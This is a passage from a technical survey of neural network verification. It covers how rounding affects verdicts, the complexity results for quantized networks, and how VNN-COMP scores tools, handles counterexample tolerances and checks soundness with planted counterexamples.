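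The reply therefore works for a network from a trusted source, in a known number format, if someone has checked that its rounding errors are small. Murray's certificate checks this by calculating the margin needed for each network and input. Requiring this margin makes almost no difference on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the margin needed for a proof can be much larger than the actual rounding errors.

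Rounding may change the verdict more often on competition instances than on ordinary test images, because some benchmarks leave out the images that are easy to prove, which tend to have a large lead. Differences in arithmetic can also invalidate counterexamples, as in VNN-COMP 2025, where some worked on one machine but not on another. VNN-COMP records only whether a property holds, so a proof with a lead of one billionth counts the same as a proof with a lead of ten, and the published results don't show how many proofs would still hold after accounting for rounding.

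## Whether running times in different arithmetics can be compared

A running time is informative only if we know which problem the tool solved. In the 2021 comparison on ACAS Xu, ESBMC and Neurify took similar times, but ESBMC may have had only a few hundred inputs to cover. Sena and colleagues note that quantization makes verification harder in theory. If that applied to their problem, similar times would count in favour of ESBMC, the fixed-point tool.

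### What the complexity results assume

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the effort to solve them grows with their size in the worst case. A problem is in NP if a short hint is enough to confirm a "yes" answer quickly (in polynomial time). In verification, "yes" means that a counterexample exists. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP.

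Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks over the real numbers is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short hint that lets it be checked in polynomial time. A counterexample can serve as the hint if it has few enough digits, but the original proof did not show that such a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange's hint lists which ReLUs are active. In the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2), the hint "both active" reduces the output to 3x1 + x2, with the conditions 2x1 − 3x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + 4x2 ≥ 0. Linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time.

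To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate logical formulas into networks. Real inputs have to imitate true and false, which this piece of network achieves:

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

For x between 0 and 1, z is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring z = 0 excludes all values in between. The problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output.

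Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Their proof translates formulas of the form "for every x1 there is an x2 such that …" into networks. For example, the formula "for every x1 there is an x2 that differs from it" becomes a network that uses 2-bit numbers, with one bit position for each value of x1. The network represents x1 by the constant 01 and takes the two bits for x2 from its input, such as 10. The property requires the two numbers to differ in both positions. A formula with k "for every" variables needs numbers with 2^k bits, so 30 such variables require more than a billion bits per neuron.

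The proof relies on the bit width being written in binary, so that a width of 2^30 adds only 31 digits to the problem's size. It also relies on properties being able to apply bitwise "and", "or" and "not" to whole words. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić acknowledge that a language with these operations is strictly more expressive than the combinations of linear inequalities that most properties use. Their theorem does not show that verification is PSPACE-hard for ordinary properties, which set an interval for each input and linear conditions on the outputs.

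*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, separates the two assumptions:

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, width stated separately in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, widths stated separately in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

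For a network that is already quantized, the counterexample can serve as the hint. It needs only as many bits per input as the format has, and running the network confirms it. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to PSPACE to the property language, and Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić to the quantized network. According to the table, neither raises the complexity to PSPACE unless the width can be exponentially larger than its description.

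The proof for linear properties with a separately stated width seems incomplete. It gets a short hint from a linear program, but a rounded network is not linear. Halving a number, rounding down and doubling the result returns the original number only if its last bit is 0. A linear property can therefore require an input whose last bit is 1, and in a format with a billion fractional bits, writing down that input takes a billion bits. This gap doesn't matter for deployed networks, whose numbers have at most a few dozen bits.

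For practical formats and ordinary properties, both problems are NP-complete, so complexity theory gives no reason to treat the fixed-point tool's task as harder. But this doesn't imply that the running times are equal. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that verifying quantized networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with real-valued solvers, which is a stronger claim than their result supports. Any NP-complete problem can be translated into any other in polynomial time, but that time can still be very long, and the best known algorithms for the two problems may differ greatly.

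### Counting inputs and counting cases

A quantized network has a finite number of possible inputs in the region, so a tool could try them all. A tool for exact arithmetic could instead go through every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Quantization may therefore make a problem smaller when the region contains fewer inputs than there are ReLU combinations.

| Network and region | Inputs after quantization | Combinations of ReLU cases |
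|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 1, rescaled inputs in steps of 1/16 | 289 | 2^300 |
| MNIST network of Giacobbe and colleagues, pixels change by at most 1 | up to 3^784, about 2^1243 | 3^96, about 2^152 |

The MNIST network has 96 hidden neurons, each with three cases because its ReLU also has an upper limit. Real tools skip most inputs and most cases, so these numbers don't predict running times. A coarse format can still make a problem with few inputs trivial, but an image has far too many pixels for this to help.

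Finer formats have more possible inputs and need larger formulas. Multiplying two b-bit numbers with a simple circuit takes about b² one-bit products, or 36 for 6 bits and 1,024 for 32 bits. The rounded activation function also has more steps. None of these three increases affects exact-arithmetic tools, because the problem they solve does not depend on the number of bits.

### Time against the number of bits

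Giacobbe and colleagues measured how the median time of their bit-vector verifier grew on this MNIST network:

| Bits | Median time | Increase over one bit fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 min | – |
| 7 | 1 h 29 min | 4.9 times |
| 8 | 3 h 41 min | 2.5 times |
| 9 | 5 h 34 min | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 8 h 58 min | 1.6 times |

They describe this as roughly doubling with every bit, which fits the average, although most of the growth comes at the start. The input pixels kept 8 bits throughout, so the number of inputs in each region stayed the same. The growth must therefore come from the weights and the values inside the network.

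On the flower and vowel networks of Sena and colleagues, running times tended to rise up to about 15 bits but showed almost no trend from 16 bits on. Individual times ranged over six orders of magnitude. The median times rose only partly with the number of bits for the flower networks, and not at all for the vowel networks. Some properties took nearly the same time whatever the number of bits, others varied erratically, and a few took somewhat longer with more bits. Sena and colleagues suspect that the size of the input region and the number of active neurons predict the running time better than the number of bits does.

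The inputs also became finer in these experiments. The flower network has at most 16 different inputs at 6 bits and about 2 × 10^31 with 26 fractional bits. The running times stopped rising long before that point, so the solver was clearly not working through the inputs one by one.

Very short words did not always make verification easy. On the vowel network, 25 runs timed out. Of these, 20 used 14 bits or fewer, and none used 22 bits or more. The published results do not include an explanation.

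The two studies are compatible, because Giacobbe and colleagues stopped at 10 bits, where Sena and colleagues also saw times rise. But the studies used different solvers and networks of very different sizes. Verdicts also change at short word lengths, so some of the differences in time may arise because one run completed a proof while another stopped early at a counterexample. There is no reliable factor for converting a time at 8 bits into one at 32 bits, let alone into a time in exact arithmetic.

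### Giving both kinds of tool the same quantized network

A direct way to make running times comparable is to write the quantized network, including its rounding, with ordinary mathematical operations. A tool that works with real numbers then verifies the same function as a bit-vector tool.

VNN-COMP has included binarized networks since Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed a traffic-sign benchmark, described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In these networks, weights, activations or both can only be −1 or 1. The two researchers trained the networks on German traffic signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese ones. The properties require the predicted sign to stay the same when pixel values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark was still in use in 2026, with the same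 limits on pixel changes.

If a layer's weights and activations are all −1 or 1, every sum is a whole number. 32-bit floating point represents whole numbers exactly up to 2^24, so the real-valued function and the running program give the same result in any order of additions. Rounding errors can still occur in layers with other weights or inputs.

The translation is fair in that every tool gets the same function, but it puts the exact-arithmetic tools at a disadvantage. A binarized neuron jumps from −1 to 1 when its sum crosses zero. If the sum can lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the output can vary by 2, whereas a ReLU's output would vary by only 0.1. This makes linear bounds very loose, which probably explains why no tool proved any of these properties in 2026. According to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023), only four of the seven tools in the 2023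 competition produced results on the benchmark. A verifier built for binarized networks might do much better, and its times would be directly comparable with those of the other tools.

For networks with more bits, the missing operation is rounding down, or "floor". The small network with inputs truncated to six fractional bits can be written as

g(x1, x2) = f(⌊64x1⌋/64, ⌊64x2⌋/64)

At (0.749, 0.498), g gives 2.6875 over the real numbers, the same value as the fixed-point program. A tool that supports floor can therefore find the violation of the 2.7 threshold without modelling any bits. In the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers list floor among the functions their tool supports.

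A tool that calculates in floating point can give wrong results near the jumps in the floor function. If it computes 47.9999999 where the exact value is 48, floor returns 47. Bit-vector tools don't have this problem because they calculate with whole numbers.

Manino and colleagues translated in the other direction, turning competition networks into C code for software verifiers. They cite an earlier comparison in which software verifiers timed out more often than neural network verifiers. As with the results on NeuroCodeBench, floating point alone may not explain the difference.

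### Reporting verdicts beside times

If each tool keeps its own arithmetic, a comparison can at least report how often their verdicts agree. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for Reluplex, which verified the real-valued MNIST network, and their own tool, which verified the quantized versions. The published percentages for 244 images correspond to these counts:

| Bits | Both robust | Only the real-valued network robust | Only the quantized network robust | Neither robust | Verdicts differ |
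|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 | 28% |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 8% |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 3% |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.8% |

At 6 bits, most of the disagreement seems to come from images that the quantized network misclassifies even without perturbation. There are 65 of these among the 244 images, and the published accuracies suggest that they count as not robust. If so, they make up at least 52 of the 61 images in the third column, and a test run would have revealed them without a verifier.

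Even when neither network is robust on an image, an attack found for the real-valued network may fail on the quantized one. At 10 bits, neither network was robust on 20 images, and about four of the attacks found for the real-valued network failed on the quantized one. At 7 bits, about one of 17 failed. Giacobbe and colleagues see a trend, reasoning that attacks have to be more precisely targeted at higher precision, but the trend rests on only a handful of images.

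The comparison also leaves out 56 of the 300 images because at least one method timed out on them. Some of these may be close to the limit of robustness, where rounding is most likely to change the verdict, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher.

Giacobbe and colleagues compared only verdicts and gave no running times for Reluplex. With those times, a developer could have judged how much longer exact modelling takes and what it gains. At 10 bits, for example, the bit-vector tool needed a median of nearly nine hours per image, while Reluplex's verdict about the real-valued network was also right for the quantized one in 242 of 244 cases. That may be good enough for a quick estimate. However, Reluplex's verdict does not guarantee the quantized network's behaviour on any particular image, so the two running times would still be for different tasks.

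### Proving a margin larger than the rounding error

An exact-arithmetic tool can give the same guarantee as a bit-vector tool by proving a stronger property. Suppose the deployed program's output never differs from the exact output by more than E. If the tool proves that the exact output is always at least T + E, then the program's output is always at least T.

In the small network, the only error comes from truncating the inputs to six fractional bits, which lowers each input by less than 1/64. The sum inside the first ReLU therefore changes by less than (2 + 3)/64, and the sum inside the second by less than (1 + 4)/64. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the output changes by less than 10/64, or about 0.156.

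At the input (0.749, 0.498), the exact output is 2.745, so the truncated network's output must be above 2.745 − 0.156 = 2.589. This guarantees that it meets a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 2.7, which the truncated network violates.

The bound of 10/64 is larger than necessary because it ignores the direction of the errors. Truncation can only lower the inputs. Lowering x2 reduces the second sum but increases the first, so the two effects partly cancel. The output therefore falls by less than 5/64, or 0.078. This raises the guaranteed output to 2.667, which would also meet a threshold of 2.6. The actual fall at this input is 0.0575.

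The same method works for a region. With x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.45 and 0.55, the exact minimum is 2.55, and the tighter error bound guarantees that the truncated network stays above 2.47. After truncation, the region contains only 8 × 8 = 64 distinct inputs, and the lowest output among them is 2.5. So the property from the first section, an output of at least 2.51, holds in exact arithmetic but fails after truncation, at least if the program compares the output with exactly 2.51. A tool that had to prove the margin would correctly have failed to certify the property.

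For a classifier, let f_c be the exact score of the required class c and f_j that of a rival class j. If the program's scores differ from the exact ones by at most E_c and E_j, the program chooses c on every input x in the region whenever

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > E_c + E_j for every x in the region and every j ≠ c

If the same bound E applies to all scores, the required class must lead by more than 2E for a proof in exact arithmetic to hold for the program. An exact counterexample in which some rival leads by more than 2E is also a counterexample for the program. Between these limits, the exact-arithmetic tool has to answer "unknown" for the program, although running the program on a suspected counterexample may still settle the question.

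The width of this undecided band depends mainly on the number of fractional bits. Rounding the weights can cause large errors, but a user can avoid them by giving the exact-arithmetic tool the rounded weights. This leaves only the rounding between layers. Suppose the inputs are exact, each of three layers rounds its result down to a multiple of the format's step, and the absolute weights entering each neuron after the first layer add up to 6. The error is less than 1 step after the first layer, 6 × 1 + 1 = 7 steps after the second and 6 × 7 + 1 = 43 steps after the third. With four fractional bits, 43 steps are about 2.7, so the required class would have to lead by 5.4. In the network of Giacobbe and colleagues, hidden values can't exceed 7, and few images are likely to have such a lead. With ten fractional bits, the class would have to lead by only 0.084.

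A comparison on these terms would count the time needed to calculate E as well as the proof time. It would also have to report how many properties each tool settled, since an exact-arithmetic tool could be fast on properties with a large margin and fail on the rest. Neither Giacobbe and colleagues nor Sena and colleagues ran such a test. Murray came close with certificates for floating-point networks, but compared them with certificates that ignore rounding, not with a tool that models every rounding step. The results therefore show how many proofs are lost because of the margin, but not whether the margin saves time.

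## How a competition decides which verdict is right

The organisers need to know the right verdicts to count wrong answers, but for most VNN-COMP instances nobody knows them beforehand. Going by the majority would be risky because many of the tools use similar methods and could share a mistake. The organisers instead rely on the fact that a reported violation comes with an input that anyone can test by running the network once, whereas a tool that reports "holds" submits no evidence.

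### Replaying counterexamples

When tools disagree, the organisers place the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. It has to submit a file with the input and the network's output for that input. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some files in 2025 omitted the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation, and the rules were ambiguous about such cases. The organisers therefore ignored all submitted outputs. They ran the network on each submitted input with ONNX Runtime, a common program for executing ONNX files, and checked whether the result violated the property.

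If any tool submits a counterexample that violates the property when run in ONNX Runtime, every "holds" answer counts as wrong. If no tool does, every "holds" answer counts as correct, whether or not the tool proved anything. Because ONNX Runtime rounds, a "holds" answer backed by a correct proof over the reals can count as wrong if an input violates the property only in floating point.

### Two sets of results for 2025

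The organisers presented the 2025 results in July. While preparing the written report, they discovered that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, which they attribute to floating-point rounding. They had not noticed such differences in earlier editions. In November, Wu told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025) that the report would contain two sets of results. In the first, which determines the official ranking, a counterexample has to violate the property with no tolerance when replayed. The second allows it to miss by up to 0.000001.

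| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Violations found (both sets) | Correct "holds" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,082 | 1,493 → 1,493 | 0 → 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,055 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 5 → 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,018 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 0 → 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 946 | 926 → 908 | 2 → 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 354 | 747 → 728 | 0 → 19 |
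| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 786 | 810 → 810 | 0 → 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 317 | 1,122 → 740 | 55 → 437 |

As Wu points out, the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. But it raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495.

The number of violations found stayed the same for every tool, even though a tolerance lets more counterexamples pass. Correct "holds" answers fell by exactly as much as wrong answers rose. This is probably because a tool got its 10 points for a near miss with or without the tolerance, and the tolerance affected only whether the near miss could refute another tool's "holds".

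The MetaRoom benchmark, which tests image classifiers against small camera movements, supports this. Without tolerance, α,β-CROWN got credit for 5 violations and PyRAT for 97 proofs. The benchmark has only 100 instances, so at least two properties counted as both violated and proved. With tolerance, α,β-CROWN kept its 5 violations and two of PyRAT's proofs were counted as errors.

### Neither set was right throughout

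All 433 answers that changed come from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool | "Holds" answers that became wrong | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 382 | 64.4 → 0 |
| CIFAR100 | NNV | 19 | 100 → 0 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 | 36.0 → 0 |
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 | 84.0 → 0 |
| MetaRoom | PyRAT | 2 | 100 → 68.7 |

The tolerance gave the right result on SoundnessBench. All 50 instances that year had a built-in counterexample, so every "holds" verdict was wrong. The official results still count 30 such verdicts from CORA and NeuralSAT as correct.

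The tolerance may have caused correct proofs to be penalized on MetaRoom. PyRAT ran without a graphics processor in 2025, so its developers' guarantee of floating-point soundness applied. The two properties may well hold over the real numbers, but by so little that the replayed output came within a millionth of violating them. For these two answers, PyRAT lost the 20 points it had earned and another 300 in penalties.

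CIFAR100 explains the swap in the ranking. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties hold, although α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29. Without tolerance, none of those counterexamples counted against NNV, which got the full 100 points. α,β-CROWN got 67.9, and the 32.1 points it lost here were nearly all of the 33.1 it lost in total. NNV's developers write that one of their methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. If they used it on CIFAR100, the official results place a statistical estimate above α,β-CROWN's proofs.

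On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances and found 647 violations. Its verdicts contradicted 403 of SobolBox's "holds" answers, but only 21 of these counted as wrong without tolerance. The number of remaining cases, 382, suggests a common cause, plausibly rounding at the edges of the input regions. Searches for counterexamples often end at an edge, which the number format may not be able to represent exactly. In the small network from the first section, x1 must be at least 0.7, but the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.69999999. This lies just outside the region, so a strict check rejects it.

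### The rule adopted for 2026

Ladner and colleagues object that a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. It enlarges the region, and a property that holds in the original region may fail in the larger one. One tool could then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both would be right. For 2026 the organisers therefore treated inputs and outputs differently:

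| Input | Output when replayed | Points | Refutes another tool's "holds"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
| Inside the region | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | 10 | no |
| Outside the region | Any | −150 | no |
| Inside the region | Misses by more than 0.0001 | −150 | no |

They also fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime and the other software, and replayed every counterexample on a CPU. But they ran each replay on the type of machine the team had chosen for its tool, so two teams that submitted the same input could in principle get different results.

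Under this rule, PyRAT would have kept its points for MetaRoom. But the rule still allows contradictory verdicts to both count. In a new 50-instance benchmark on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT got credit for 17 violations each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property counted as both proved and violated. α,β-CROWN came first on this benchmark with 500 points to the others' 490, a lead of one answer.

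The strict check on inputs probably had a larger effect. The reports for 2025 and 2026 list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, yet its wrong answers on safeNLP rose from 0 to 86. nnenum's rose from 0 to 54, but its code had changed. The cause isn't certain, because the competition also drew new instances and the published totals don't separate rejected counterexamples from wrong "holds" answers. NeuralSAT would have taken third place with about 1,814.7 points, ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6, if the organisers had ignored those 86 answers instead of penalising them.

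The count of wrong answers can be misleading. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, had 955, more than all other tools together, and finished last with no points. Shriver attributes the result partly to a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. On safeNLP, where other tools found 662 violations, Agate had 661 wrong answers, most of which were probably correct verdicts with unusable counterexamples. The penalty is the same as for a false proof, which is a much more serious fault for a user who needs to trust "holds".

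Jia and Rinard's objection to fixed safety margins also applies to the tolerance of 0.0001, which is large for a network whose outputs are a few thousandths and tiny for one that adds numbers in the millions. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it makes the verdicts on borderline cases reproducible but doesn't ensure that they hold for every implementation.

### What the scoring rewards

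One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, but a wrong "holds" is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample that passes the check. In 2026 no tool found a violation in NN4Sys, VGGNet16, ViT or YOLO, so a program that always printed "holds" would have scored 100 on each. On LinearizeNN, with one known violation among 60 instances, it would have scored 73. It would have scored almost nothing elsewhere, but its hundreds of errors would not have reduced its overall score, because negative totals count as zero. Altogether it would have earned about 475 points, more than SobolBox earned that year (450.8).

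SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by local search, and answers "holds" if the most extreme outputs it finds satisfy the property. Its developer, Sarthak Das, openly calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because a more extreme output may exist between the samples. These "holds" answers made up 1,122 of its 1,439 credited answers in 2025, when it scored 593.3 without tolerance. Das broke no rule. The organisers can penalise only errors they can demonstrate, and an unsound method often gives correct answers.

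A tool gets no extra credit for controlling its rounding errors, so careful rounding helps a team win only if it prevents errors that a rival can expose. PyRAT's floating-point guarantee doesn't cover graphics processors, but its team moved to a machine with one in 2026 and finished third, as before.

The top tools' results are more reassuring. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no wrong answers in the 2026 regular track, and α,β-CROWN had one. On ACAS Xu, five tools each proved 139 properties, and no counterexample contradicted them. Such agreement is good evidence when the tools use different methods. It is weaker evidence between α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, because both build on the auto_LiRPA library and could inherit the same bug from it.

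### Planted counterexamples

A benchmark with known answers can expose a verifier's error without relying on another tool. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed SoundnessBench for this purpose, following *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024), a paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues about networks with hidden counterexamples. The benchmark's designers know a counterexample exists because they put it there, and they build the networks so that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find it.

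A network with a single input shows how a counterexample can hide. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the property require a positive output from

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − 1000·|x − 0.3|)

where two more ReLUs compute the absolute value. At x = 0.3 the output is −1, so the property fails. Further than 0.001 from this point, the output is always 1 and the gradient is zero, so a search that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. A random input finds the violation with a probability of one in a thousand. SoundnessBench uses much larger image-sized networks, with about 12,000 inputs, where random sampling has far less chance of success.

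The 2026 results confirm that the counterexamples are well hidden. SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient attack, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. On TinyImageNet, the same attack found 35 violations, nearly as many as the best tool, which found 39.

In 2025 every instance had a counterexample, and the benchmark's public description stated this, so a developer could have made a tool pass by suppressing "holds" on these files. The 2026 version prevents this by including properties that appear to hold. Five tools proved 14 of the 60, and no one refuted them. CORA, which had 18 wrong proofs in 2025, had no errors in 2026, while NeuralSAT still had 8.

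The organisers don't yet use the planted answers in scoring, but they write in both years' reports that they will explore treating known answers as the ground truth. Doing so would have caught all 30 false proofs in 2025 without any tolerance. It would not have helped with ACT's claim to have proved all 200 ViT properties, because the competition's SoundnessBench contains only simple feedforward and residual networks. Ladner and colleagues refer readers to Zhou's paper for tests that include vision transformers.

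### A Boolean formula as a network

The correct verdicts in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark come from logic, as they do for the networks built from logical formulas in NeuroCodeBench. The benchmark has 100 random formulas, of which 50 can be satisfied and 50 can't. They have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives joined by "or", and a formula is satisfied when all its clauses are true. Each formula becomes a network with one hidden layer, which has one ReLU per clause and two per variable.

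Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

which is true only if a is false and b is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause fails when none of its alternatives is true, so ReLU(1 − number of true alternatives) is 1 for a failed clause and 0 otherwise. For the second clause, the number of true alternatives is (1 − a) + b, which gives ReLU(a − b). An encoding that fits Manino's description is therefore

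y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

This output reaches 1 only if no clause fails. A second output excludes inputs between 0 and 1, with the same device as in Sälzer and Lange's proof:

y2 = 1 − ReLU(a − ½) − ReLU(½ − a) − ReLU(b − ½) − ReLU(½ − b)

It is 0 if both inputs are 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The specification describes a violation as an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0:

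| a | b | y1 | y2 | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | no |

The last row shows why the second output is necessary. Adding the clause (a or not b) to the formula subtracts ReLU(b − a) from y1, so the third row drops to 0 and no counterexample remains. The correct verdict is then "holds", although a = b = ½ still gives y1 = 1.

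Rounding hardly matters in these networks. Every value in the table is exact in floating point, and when a formula has no solution, inputs close to 0 or 1 give a y1 near or below 0, far from the required 1. A wrong "holds" or a false counterexample therefore points to a fault in the tool rather than a dispute about arithmetic. A tool that returns 0.9999999 instead of 1 misses both conditions by a ten-millionth, which is within the 2026 tolerance on outputs.

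SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on this benchmark in 2025. The 2026 version has a separate search for networks with binary inputs and outputs. This search never answers "holds", and it found 49 of the 50 counterexamples without an error. This is an improvement for such networks, but it is little evidence about whether SobolBox's other "holds" answers are correct, and Das still describes those as unsound. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark in 2026 and none on any other regular benchmark. A benchmark with known answers can reveal faults that ordinary benchmarks miss, but only in the kinds of network it contains.

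### Proofs that another program can check

A tool could also submit evidence for "holds". In the small network from the first section, the output is ReLU(2x1 − 3x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4x2), and the property requires at least 2.51. A ReLU is never smaller than its input multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1. Applying this to the first ReLU, and using λ = 1 for the second, gives

output ≥ λ(2x1 − 3x2) + (x1 + 4x2) = (1 + 2λ)x1 + (4 − 3λ)x2

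Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.45, where it equals 2.5 + 0.05λ. Setting λ = 0 gives 2.5, the bound from plain intervals, λ = ½ gives Neurify's 2.525, and λ = 1 gives 2.55, the true minimum. The verifier may need a long search to find a good λ, but the whole proof then consists of that number and a few multiplications.

When a verifier splits the region, the proof lists the parts and gives the multipliers for each. The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole region and repeats the calculation for every part. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits, so the checker can be a much smaller program that is less likely to contain bugs.

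The verifier can search in fast floating-point arithmetic as long as the checker calculates exactly, because an error in the search can then make a proof fail but can't make a false proof pass. For example, if rounding turns λ = 1 into 0.9999999, a checker that uses exact fractions obtains the bound 2.549999995, which is still enough. A checker with uncontrolled rounding could accept a false proof. Outward rounding, as in PyRAT, would be faster than fractions but give slightly looser bounds.

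Checking a proof takes more computation than replaying a counterexample, which takes one run of the network. A proof with 100,000 parts takes 100,000 calculations, each of which may take as long as a run. Exact fractions add to the computation because numbers gain digits with every multiplication. After the 16 weight layers of VGGNet16, a value could need several hundred bits. Graphics processors, which make the search fast, are designed for much shorter numbers.

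Like the 2025 organisers, Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "holds" verdicts a longer-term goal. They cite work on producing such proofs by Omri Isac and colleagues (2022), Yizhak Elboher and colleagues (2025) and Hai Duong and colleagues (2026). Duong develops NeuralSAT, and two of the competition's organisers worked with Elboher, so people involved in the competition already have the expertise. If proofs were mandatory, statistical estimates would no longer earn points, and neither would SobolBox's "holds" answers. The proofs would also make it possible to check whether ACT proved the 77 ViT properties that no other tool could.

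A proof checked in exact fractions covers only the real-valued network. To cover a program that rounds, the proof must also include a bound on the rounding error, as Murray's certificates do, and the checker must verify that bound.

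## Whether published comparisons can be reproduced

Reproducing a comparison can mean rerunning the original files, repeating the study on another machine, or testing whether its conclusion holds for other networks. A comparison may be reproducible in one of these senses but not another. When Zhang and colleagues reran the bit-vector verifier of Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić on what appear to be the original instances, the number it solved was within three of the published count for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It solved a much smaller share of instances on a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves.

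The two papers also disagree on whether the original network has one hidden layer or two. The developers' count of 52,650 parameters fits two. Readers can't settle the question from the papers alone, though anyone with the files could do so quickly.

### The four tools without usable code

Sena and colleagues left four existing methods for quantized networks out of their 2021 comparison because they judged that none came with reliable code. The four cases differ more than this judgment suggests.

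Baranowski and colleagues state that they published their benchmarks and both implementations of their fixed-point theory. They also give the exact versions of the five SMT solvers they ran, the processor, and the limits of 1,200 seconds and 8 gigabytes per problem. That is most of what someone would need to repeat their solver comparison. However, their software solves formulas, so a user who wants to verify a network has to write it as a formula first.

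Amir and colleagues cite a public GitHub repository for their artifact (the code and data behind a paper's experiments). Their tool extends Marabou to binarized layers. The ACAS Xu networks have no such layers, so the tool would presumably have behaved like Marabou on them, and Sena and colleagues did run Marabou.

The complaint applies best to Giacobbe and colleagues, whose references include no link to their code. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić still built their verifier on that code later the same year. Henzinger and Lechner had worked on both papers, so they could make a comparison that was not possible for outsiders.

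The remaining method, Jia and Rinard's input quantization, can verify a network by evaluating it at every point of a grid. A reader could reimplement this evaluation from the description, but the published times depend on networks that Jia and Rinard trained themselves.

Sena and colleagues may have tried some of this code and failed to get it working, but they don't describe any attempts. Linked code can also stop working as compilers, libraries and solver interfaces change. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the code from 2020 and 2021 still runs.

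The comparison in the 2021 paper is only partly repeatable. The code of *QNNVerifier*, the tool later developed from that work, is on Zenodo, which keeps a permanent record of each upload. The paper gives the version of ESBMC (6.6.0) and the full commands for ESBMC and Frama-C. For Marabou and Neurify it links to code repositories without naming a version, and the Neurify link leads to ReluVal instead. A reader can therefore repeat the ESBMC runs much more closely than those of the other tools.

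### Settings, licences and versions

The program that wins a competition may differ from the one users download. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's developers keep their 2025 entry in a separate repository and ask people to use the main version for everything except reproducing the competition results. CORA's entry also has its own repository. Separate repositories preserve the entries for later reruns, but the official ranking doesn't directly apply to a tool's main version.

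Some teams also adapt their settings to the benchmarks. NNV's developers write that they tailor their approach to each benchmark, and PyRAT can use different methods for different benchmarks, but NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning. Each team's scripts include its tuned settings, so tuning doesn't prevent others from rerunning the competition. However, no tuned settings exist for a new network. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, as König points out, so outsiders can't easily find good ones.

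Some tools also depend on commercial software or have restrictive licences. For 2025, Kaulen and colleagues list these requirements:

| Tool | Place | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | Gurobi |
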